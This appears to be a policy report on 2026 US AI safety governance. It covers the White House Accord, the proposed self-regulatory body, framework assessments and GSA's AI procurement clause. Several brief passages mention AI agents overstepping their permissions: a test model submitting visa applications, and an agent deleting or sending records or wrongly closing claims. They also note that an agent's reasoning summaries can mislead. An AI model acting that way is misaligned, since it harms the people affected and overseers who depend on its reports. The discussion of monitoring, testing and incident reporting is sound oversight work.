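President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI.

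The companies largely wrote the text themselves. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a state dinner the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the White House lunch, and Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

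The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. The table follows the description in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and adds what an assessor would still need to know.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to | What remains undefined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and what result should stop a training run or release |
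| Internal checking team | Check that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems | The team's size and skills, and whether it can stop work |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have someone independent assess whether the controls work | What counts as independent, how much the auditor may see, how often audits happen, and who reads the report |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the other layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | How quickly the committee must act, and what follows if it doesn't |

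Large companies use similar arrangements to manage financial risk, and they can work well. A separate team may catch a failed control that the people running it have missed, and an auditor may notice problems that a colleague would rather overlook. But these checks depend on the controls the developer sets for itself. If those are weak, its checking team, auditor and board can all honestly report that the controls work as intended.

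The Accord has no penalties or timetable. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), an AFP news agency story, reports that the document is under 400 words long and includes no way to hold a company liable for a breach. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that the audit was the document's strongest tool but would not stop incidents. He also thought that companies could not simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation were growing. Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

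Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which in practice seems to mean that a company that broke it would face embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which gives them some reason to make the voluntary version succeed. But as Rugaber and colleagues report, Trump promised on the same day that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. A week earlier, he had talked of watching the industry closely through the Justice Department. If the companies signed because they feared regulation, Trump removed much of that fear before they had implemented anything.

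The companies already took some of these measures or had promised to. The Accord is incomplete as a safety requirement, but it is still useful because competitors signed the same four commitments and officials can build on them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, became responsible for filling in the details. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

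Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

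The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, weak corrective action or attempts to avoid responsibility. But they did not publish a deadline for notification, and the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. The warning could become a requirement if the reporting system specified what developers must report, to whom and how soon.

### Letting industry write its own standards

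The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The idea of an industry body was already months old. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body in July that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. Six days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

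All three plans take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American firms that sell securities. It is the best-known self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a body through which an industry polices its own members.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, predicts that Clayton will implicitly approve the six companies' creation of a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, an SRO. The task force has not announced such a plan.

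Industry has advantages in writing standards. Its engineers know the costs and the tests at first hand and could revise a test within weeks, whereas NIST spent 15 months on two drafts of its misuse guidance. The government may also lack the capacity to write standards itself. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting AI risks or judging developers' attempts to reduce them (his paper is summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

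One objection is that companies would choose standards they already meet. Nguyen, who favours self-regulation under the right conditions, expects that the six companies, left to themselves, would measure only whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber, biology and chemistry, and how controllable it is. They might pay little attention to leaks of personal data and harm to children. He proposes that a national laboratory or similar centre help set security priorities, and that civil society groups nominate an organisation to represent the public. Companies that deploy AI in finance and health care would join as another class of member. If the SRO rejected their advice, these groups could say so publicly or appeal to an official appointed by the task force.

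*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) argues from experience in finance that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker than its supporters suggest. Nguyen attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and its independent board, which includes directors who represent the public. In a body of six AI developers, each member would judge a direct rival that would soon judge it in return. FINRA also has legal authority. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong, the SEC must approve FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing that business. A developer that disliked a ruling from a purely voluntary AI body could resign and keep operating.

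Congress could make membership compulsory, but American courts limit how much power the government can hand to a private organisation. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Competitors that agree to delay their products may also break competition law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that such a body's viability would depend on design choices, and the choices affected by these legal limits are probably the hardest.

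Industry could reasonably draft the test methods while a public body sets the pass marks and decides who checks compliance. Developers know more than officials about running tests, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept.

Auditors need rules as well. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market protects firms that do the work properly from others that undercut them. The writer has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound. The Accord asks for an auditor without saying what an adequate audit involves, so a company can satisfy it by hiring the cheapest auditor.

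Stock exchanges can also set AI safety standards. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), a press release, describes proposals to require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. An exchange can enforce its standards on the companies it lists, although a company that finds them too demanding can list elsewhere.

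### The British approach

Six companies have signed the Accord, which has very little technical content. AISI, by contrast, is developing detailed technical practices, but it does not seek to mandate them and has no comparable set of signatures. Developers can learn more from AISI about what to do, although critics can more easily hold companies to the Accord because they signed it.

The UK has preferred this approach since before AISI existed. In October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out nine processes for developers to consider, including model evaluations, protection of model weights, and plans to pause development if a model crossed a risk threshold without agreed safeguards. The government called the list "a potential menu" and said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination.

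The document usefully advised developers to define risk thresholds specifically enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one.

Earlier guidance had offered developers a set of practices to choose from. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. The first sixteen companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish theirs.

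### Whether developers keep their commitments

There are several ways to fall short of a voluntary agreement, and they need different remedies, though critics often describe them all as broken promises. Microsoft can't break the Accord because it never signed. A signatory with weak controls may not have broken it either, because a breach is clear only when the promise is specific enough to check, and nobody has defined "robust".

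#### The 2025 assessment of safety frameworks

The most detailed evidence on vagueness comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after Seoul. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons.

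Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to missing science.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of the twelve |
| --- | --- | --- |
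| Governance, such as audit and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying one another, possibly because developers can borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. These results make the Accord look somewhat better, because its upper layers are nearly all governance. An internal checking team would be a real change for several developers if they set one up properly.

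The frameworks did badly on the British test from 2023. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most companies qualified important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measured their own risk against their competitors', so they could all become more dangerous together without any company breaking its commitments. Some had also weakened their commitments in revisions without a clear justification.

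These scores measure what companies put in writing. A developer could run excellent controls and describe them badly, or the reverse. Siméon Campos co-wrote the assessment and is also lead author of the framework behind its benchmark, so the percentages show how close each company comes to SaferAI's idea of good practice. A score of 34% doesn't mean Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. The comparisons between companies and between areas are more useful than the totals.

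#### Evidence about conduct

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the company had published no adequate evidence of protecting its weights, though it may have protected them well.

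Clear breaches are easiest to identify when a commitment has a deadline. METR's 2025 count of twelve published frameworks implies that eight of the twenty companies in the Seoul commitments had not published one. In February 2025 xAI released a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August. No government penalised xAI, and 13 months later Musk signed the Accord.

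Other cases depend on how a term is defined. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, describing the release as experimental. It published the model card, a summary of the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. Critics, including 60 British parliamentarians, accused the company of breaking its commitments. The commitments did not specify whether an experimental release counted as a release, so it is unclear whether Google broke them.

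The Accord will produce more arguments of this kind. It has no deadline, so a signatory that appoints its first external auditor in 2029 could claim to have kept its promise. The Force's working group could fix this without a new law by asking the six companies to agree to a short addition. The wording and date here are illustrative:

> By 31 March each year, starting in 2027, each signatory shall publish the name of its external auditor, the systems and records the auditor examined, the dates of the examination, and every control the auditor found not to be working. A member of the board committee shall sign the statement and confirm that it is true.

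If a company refused to agree, everyone could see that it had made no commitment. If it agreed and missed the date, it would have broken its word. If it published a false statement of fact, the FTC or the company's investors might be able to take it to court.

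## Writing safety requirements into government contracts

A supplier that breaks a government contract can lose the work and owe the government money, whereas a company that breaks the White House Accord faces embarrassment. Government buyers can also make access for testing a condition of the purchase, but AISI and CAISSI have to ask developers for it. Buyers have the most influence while suppliers are still competing for the contract, so the timing of a requirement matters.

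The main American example is GSAR 552.239-7001, a contract clause that GSA, the federal purchasing agency, brought into effect on 19 October 2026. It covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents. The clause mainly governs what happens after the contract is signed, but an agency has to make several important safety decisions before then.

### Before the award

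Officials can use market research to find out whether suppliers can meet a requirement before settling its wording. An agency that wants an AI agent to sort benefit claims might ask five suppliers how they limit the agent's network access, how quickly they can stop it, and what outside evaluators have found. If all five already restrict network access, the agency can require this at little extra cost. But if only one can produce a safety case, requiring one would leave a single bidder, so it might be better to give extra marks to bids that include one.

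The solicitation, the document that invites bids, should contain the minimum safety requirements and the test for each. American agencies have to judge bids by the criteria they published, so a losing bidder could challenge the award if officials applied a pass mark they set after reading the bids.

A supplier should declare in its bid facts that the buyer can't discover from the product, such as which models it uses, who developed them and whether any has acted outside its instructions. The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) allowed disclosure after the agency had chosen a supplier, which is too late. The contractor had up to 30 days after the award to disclose its AI systems, unless the contracting officer (the official who manages the contract) asked sooner.

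A false declaration in a bid is riskier than a false statement on a company's website. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that lies to get paid by the US government can owe three times the government's loss. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it failed to meet cybersecurity terms in defence and NASA contracts and misstated when it would fix the gaps.

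If some products will fail a test, it is best to run it before the award, while the agency can still choose another product. To save money, the agency can give every bidder a short test and run the full one only on the likely winner. The agency should test the product as its staff will use it, with the same filters, tools and document store.

Many agencies have nobody who can design such a test. On 18 March 2026, NIST's centre, then called CAISI, signed an agreement with GSA to help them. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes support for USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. The centre is to help develop methods for measuring performance, security and functionality in agencies' real work. The partners also plan guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards.

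A contractual right to test would normally cover only a finished product, so it cannot replace the centre's early access to unreleased models. NIST did not announce pass marks or a timetable, and agencies will still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### The three versions of GSA's clause

GSA published its first draft on 6 March 2026 as a planned change to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which federal agencies order goods and services. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* pointed out that GSA used the Schedule's own comment process instead of formal rulemaking and at first gave suppliers only until 20 March to comment. GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April. It promised to consider relevant comments but not to respond formally.

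On 17 June, GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by the 3 August deadline. GSA updated the memo containing the final language on 28 September, and Will (2026) reported that language on 1 October in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect 227 days after the first draft, whereas NIST took a year to get from the first draft of SP 800-171, Revision 3 to the final version.

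GSA moved quickly partly because it issued the clause as a class deviation, an authorised departure from the published regulation for a whole group of contracts. The clause works as policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a regulation through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. GSA has given no dates for the rulemaking, and the clause has no expiry date that would force the agency to begin it. Deviations can last a long time. For example, the Department of Commerce's (2025) deviation for rewritten federal purchasing rules took effect in May 2025 and continues until rescinded.

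New contracts must include the clause starting 19 October. Instructions that GSA issued in January let contracting officers adopt such changes earlier and decide whether to add them to existing contracts. GSA also planned to include the clause in a Schedule update on 6 November. In a discussion of the first draft, the law firm Bradley (2026) described a 60-day period in which suppliers could accept a change of this kind. It warned that a company that accepted without checking the terms had probably given up its chance to negotiate.

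The table compares the versions. The March and June columns follow Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The October column follows Will and an alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

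| Subject | March draft | June draft | October clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts covered | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | Contracts where an LLM processes government data, unless the LLM is incidental or part of a common commercial product | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Supply chain | The contractor answers for every company that provides the AI | Four supply-chain roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that work on the LLM and handle government data |
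| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors maximise their use of US-controlled LLMs | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down for fully open models or open-source components |
| Accuracy and bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the "unbiased AI principles" | A duty to "ensure" compliance with them | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Cost of removing a system after termination | The contractor pays reasonable costs | The contracting officer sets a cap, and the contractor first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem | The contractor pays no more than 25% of the affected order |

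One term in the March draft would have made some products less safe. GSA wanted a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and the draft barred systems from refusing requests because of their suppliers' policies. Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, so the term would have mainly affected the filters and usage rules around the models, including the safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse that AISI and CAISI had helped developers strengthen.

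The draft followed a dispute over the same issue. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Defense Department had reportedly insisted that Anthropic allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes". The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. An elected government can reasonably argue that a supplier should not decide which lawful work the government may do. But a blanket ban on refusals does not distinguish a company's political preferences from its protections against catastrophic misuse. GSA removed the ban and the broad licence in June.

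### Who has to comply

The October clause applies when the government buys a product, such as a chatbot or an agent, in which an LLM is a material feature and receives or produces government data. It does not apply to a contractor's internal use of AI, as long as the government doesn't use the tool and no government data enters it. In June GSA had exempted LLMs inside common products such as word processors. The October clause removes that exemption, which makes sense for safety because an assistant in a word processor can leak a personnel file as easily as a separate chatbot can.

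GSA had more trouble deciding who in the supply chain should be responsible. A government chatbot may come from one company, which adapted a model from another and runs it on a third company's computers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which supplies a platform for other companies' models, called it irrational to hold platform providers responsible for models they don't control. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to impose it across government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a suppliers' association, objected that contractors often can't make model providers disclose a system's intermediate steps or stop the providers' staff from reviewing content.

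Nvidia raised the opposite problem. The developer of an open-weight model may have no contract with anyone in the supply chain and may never see government data, so nobody could pass the terms down to it. Nvidia argued that the rule would have shut such developers out of government work. In its comment, the Professional Services Council welcomed several of the June revisions but called these flow-down duties unworkable (summarised in PSC, 2026).

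According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA officials acknowledged at the July session that assigning responsibility was the central challenge. GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument that duties should fall on the companies that handle the data. It dropped the four roles and now defines a subcontractor as a company that handles government data in connection with the contract. The main contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause, but only has to make "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors.

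This is much easier to follow, but it suits duties to protect data better than safety duties. If a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the model's developer never handles government data, so the clause doesn't require the developer to report a dangerous flaw it finds later. The contractor would have to discover the flaw on its own. An agency buying such a product could require the contractor to monitor the developer's security notices and repeat its own tests.

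### Data, records and changes

Most of the data terms protect the government's property and secrets. The March and June drafts gave the government ownership of what its staff typed into a system and what the system produced. They also barred suppliers from using this material to train models or inform their business decisions. The October clause defines "government usage context" to cover records that reveal how the government works, even if no single record does so alone. For example, a supplier might learn something from knowing which agencies had suddenly begun asking about one country, even without reading the answers.

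The incident notice requirement is more directly about safety. In both drafts, contractors had 72 hours to report a confirmed or suspected incident to CISA and the contracting officer. They then had to send daily updates and keep the logs for at least 90 days. The October clause also requires notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause itself.

The drafts took their definition of an incident from a federal information security law. Under that definition, an AI agent emailing a claimant's file to a stranger would probably count as an incident, but an agent wrongly closing a claim, using access the agency had given it, might not. Commenters at the July session asked GSA to extend incident reporting to behaviour that a model initiates, which would be a worthwhile addition.

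Agencies also need a record of what a system did. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the October clause, which requires a summary of an agent's recorded intermediate actions, the models it used, the sources it retrieved, and human reviewers' access. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". At the July session, commenters had warned that summaries might give false reassurance and asked for the full reasoning. Full reasoning would be better, though it too can be incomplete or misleading. For most investigations, an agency should start with the log of actions, because the log doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own behavior.

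A product can become less safe after an agency has tested it. Contractors must notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens safeguards, makes answers less truthful or materially increases bias. They must describe the change, why they made it and how they evaluated it. Since the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, agency staff may have used the weaker system for weeks before the government is notified.

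Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both versions for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. The agency can use this time to rerun its safety tests and compare the results. But a contractor that resells another company's model can't control when that company retires it, so it must pass on the retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Zava's example is a Claude model that Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026, after 61 days' notice. An agency could run an existing test in that time, but probably couldn't write one first.

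The government may also run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it. The March draft kept these benchmarks secret, but the June version required GSA to reveal them if it penalised a supplier for bias. That was a sensible compromise, because a supplier accused of failing needs to know what went wrong.

### Remedies and exit

The October clause lets the government suspend use of an LLM at any time. The March draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed its performance problems. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke it, the supplier may have to pay towards removing the system. On a $2 million order, the 25% cap would limit that payment to $500,000.

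Suspension takes effect immediately and doesn't require anyone to prove a breach first. However, an agency that relies on an AI agent to process thousands of claims a day may hesitate to switch it off. It needs another way to do the work and its data in a form that another system can read. GSA's first draft required suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats. This seemingly ordinary commercial term makes a threat to suspend an unsafe system much more credible.

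At the end of a contract, the supplier has to permanently delete government data, including backups and any model weights trained on it, and document the deletion. After an incident, this deletion may destroy evidence. The clause lets the government direct otherwise in writing, so before the contract closes, an investigator should ask the contracting officer to have the logs preserved.

The safety terms give the government information and a way to stop using a system. They don't set a minimum standard for the system's behaviour, so each agency has to add its own.

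### The budget office memoranda and "unbiased AI"

Several of GSA's terms come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. High-impact AI includes systems that help decide who receives benefits. Agencies often need information from suppliers to meet these requirements, and GSA's first draft required contractors to provide what an agency needed for its impact assessment.

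A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers procurement. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* attributes the ban on training models with government data to this memorandum, and JD Supra attributes the preference for American AI to it. The preference has a security purpose, because a foreign government could press a developer to alter a model secretly. It also favours domestic industry, and it doesn't guarantee that the models agencies buy are safe.

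The "unbiased AI principles" come from a July 2025 order in which President Trump told agencies to buy only LLMs that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In December, OMB issued guidance on applying the order to contracts. GSA gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma in its March draft. In the June draft, it dropped the example but made the requirement stricter.

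Supporters can argue that the government is entitled to choose the tools its staff use, and that officials who serve people of every political view should not depend on a tool with a hidden bias towards some of them. The order cited an AI system that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Truthfulness also matters for safety, because a model whose answers don't show their uncertainty can mislead an official about a medicine or a security risk, and users may not notice a slant that a developer deliberately introduced.

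Critics mostly object to who defines neutrality and how. Commenters told GSA that the principles lacked objective benchmarks and made contractors vouch for models they hadn't developed. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that the government should test for bias, but she worries that "unsolicited ideological content", which the government may still test for, could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the softer October wording much better than the drafts, but he worries that an official could still use it to put political pressure on a supplier.

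GSA removed most of the principles from the final clause, but contractors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, but noted that the president's order limited what GSA could do.

The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides accepted the same test. For example, an evaluator could ask a model to argue for and against the same tax policy, then compare how often it refuses, how much it writes and how accurate it is on each side. This would detect unequal treatment, but it wouldn't settle which contested claims are true. A government that wants a neutrality requirement could publish such a method and have people with opposing politics review the questions.

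### A worked clause for an AI agent

Suppose an agency is buying an agent to handle benefit claims and wants to prevent it from deleting, changing or sending records without permission. GSA's clause would help the agency learn about some failures, but it doesn't define an acceptable result. The following wording and figures are illustrative:

> (a) The agent shall not delete, change or send a government record unless the agency's written permissions allow that action or a named official has approved it.
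>
> (b) Before award, and before any new model version enters use, the agency shall run the agent in 300 scenarios from a private set, with the settings and tools its staff will use. The agent passes if it takes no action that paragraph (a) forbids. The supplier may request one retest, on new scenarios, after correcting the fault.
>
> (c) The supplier shall log every action the agent takes on a government record and the permission or approval that allowed it. The agent shall not be able to alter the log. The supplier shall give the agency direct access to the log and keep each entry for 12 months, even if the contract ends sooner.
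>
> (d) The supplier shall notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of discovering a forbidden action, whether or not it caused harm and whatever led the agent to take it.
>
> (e) If the agent takes a forbidden action while in use, the agency may suspend it and withhold payment for the period of suspension. The supplier shall correct the fault and pass the test in paragraph (b) within 30 days. If it does not, the agency may end the contract and recover the cost of moving to another system, up to 25% of the contract's annual value.

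After 300 runs without a failure, the agency could be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, if the scenarios are realistic and the runs are independent. A supplier that relied only on the model's good behaviour would find this hard to achieve. It could do much better by adding software that checks each action and blocks any that the permissions don't allow, which is what the agency should want.

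An agent that passes can still fail. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% could pass and then, handling 1,000 claims a week, take about five forbidden actions each week. Paragraph (e) therefore allows suspension without making it automatic. The agency might keep the agent running after a harmless error in one file but stop it at once if it had sent medical records to a stranger.

The phrase "whatever led the agent to take it" means the supplier must also report actions that result from a prompt injection. The contract should state that the 12-month rule for logs overrides any general duty to delete government data at the end of the contract.

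The agency also needs to write specific permissions for the agent, because permission to "manage claims" forbids almost nothing. Writing 300 realistic scenarios would be expensive for one agency, so GSA and NIST's centre could build a shared set and let each agency add a few of its own.

### Buying rules in the EU and Canada

The EU's model contractual clauses, which a group of public procurement specialists updated in March 2025, come in two versions. The full version is for systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or to assess eligibility for benefits, and the lighter version is for other systems. Public buyers can choose whether to use the clauses, but the Act itself binds suppliers within its scope.

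In the full version, the supplier agrees to manage risks throughout the contract, control the quality of its data, keep logs, enable human oversight and correct the system if it stops complying. The buyer can also audit the supplier. Unlike GSA's clause, this version is organised around how a system will be used. The same model can do people far more harm when it ranks job applicants than when it drafts newsletters.

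The European clauses leave details such as accuracy measures to annexes that the parties complete, and leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract. A buyer who attaches the clauses and fills in the annexes vaguely could therefore have neither a pass mark nor a remedy. Paragraphs (b) and (e) of the worked clause would fill those gaps.

Canada places the main duties on the departments that buy and use AI. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires a department to complete an impact assessment before it uses a system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels. From the second level up, the department must get an outside review of the system, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision.

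The Directive affects contracts because a department can't fulfil these duties if its supplier denies it access to the system. When a department buys proprietary software to make administrative decisions, it has to secure the government's right to access and test the software, and to authorise outsiders to audit it. The Directive covers only such decisions, so it would not apply to an agent that maintains a department's software. But the right to bring in an outside auditor would be a good addition to the worked clause, since few agencies could investigate an agent's failure with their own staff.

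## How far government buying power reaches

A contract clause protects the agency that signs it, but many people who favour writing safety into contracts hope developers that have to meet the government's standard will build all their models to it. Cybersecurity offers a rough precedent. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, written soon after President Biden's 2023 order on AI, CSET argues that the US government is such a major customer of leading companies that its cybersecurity framework has become the de facto standard worldwide.

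### The government's share of the market

The government is a small customer for frontier developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The OpenAI and Anthropic contracts run for two years, so each company could earn an average of $100 million a year at most. That is less than 1% of either company's annual revenue, which was about $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025 and was running at about $14 billion a year for Anthropic in February 2026.

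Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's access for $1, presumably hoping for later sales. Larger government figures mostly cover other kinds of spending. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles.

Direct sales understate the government's influence, because contractors also build frontier models into the products they sell to agencies. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is many times the value of its defence contract. But the designation was a sanction, which is much less precise than a contract term.

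American states have some buying power too, but mostly don't use it for safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 3.0% dealt with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. The median state contract in a separate 2023 dataset was worth about $1 million, too little to make a large developer change anything. States can pool their orders by adopting a contract that one of them has negotiated, but any weak clause in it then applies to every buyer.

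### One product, two products or none

A supplier that faces a new government requirement can apply it to everything it sells, make a separate government version, or decline to sell to the government. Its choice depends largely on cost. Suppose a developer earns $14 billion a year, including $100 million from government, and could maintain a separate government version for $20 million a year. If adding the required safeguard to every product would drive away 1% of its other sales, the developer would lose $139 million, so it would make the separate version. If the safeguard would drive away only 0.1% of those sales, or about $14 million, adding it to every product would be cheaper. If the loss were 1% and the separate version cost $150 million, the developer would lose least by giving up its $100 million in government sales.

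Cheap improvements are therefore the most likely to spread. In 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power. The change cost little and had no drawback for other customers, so manufacturers had no reason to keep making a wasteful version for them.

Frontier developers already make separate versions for government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), national security agencies have used dedicated models called Claude Gov since March 2025. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov's monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Claude Gov's usage policy is also looser and permits, for example, offensive cyber operations. Here, Anthropic met the government's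 needs with a less restricted version and left the commercial product unchanged.

Some requirements are harder to confine to one version of a product. A developer can switch a filter on for one customer and off for another, but it usually has one security team and one process for handling incidents. If a contract requires it to protect its model weights from theft, every customer is likely to benefit. An agency that wants to influence the wider market should therefore put more effort into requirements on the organisation than on the product.

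### The cybersecurity record

The US Defense Department has tried for a decade to improve its suppliers' security through contracts. It required companies that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information to follow NIST's SP 800-171, and at first it took their word that they did. It later created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors check many of these companies.

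| Date | Step | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2017 | Deadline for suppliers to implement SP 800-171 | The supplier |
| July 2019 | The department's inspector general reports on a sample of suppliers | Government auditors |
| January 2020 | First version of CMMC, simplified in November 2021 | Nobody yet |
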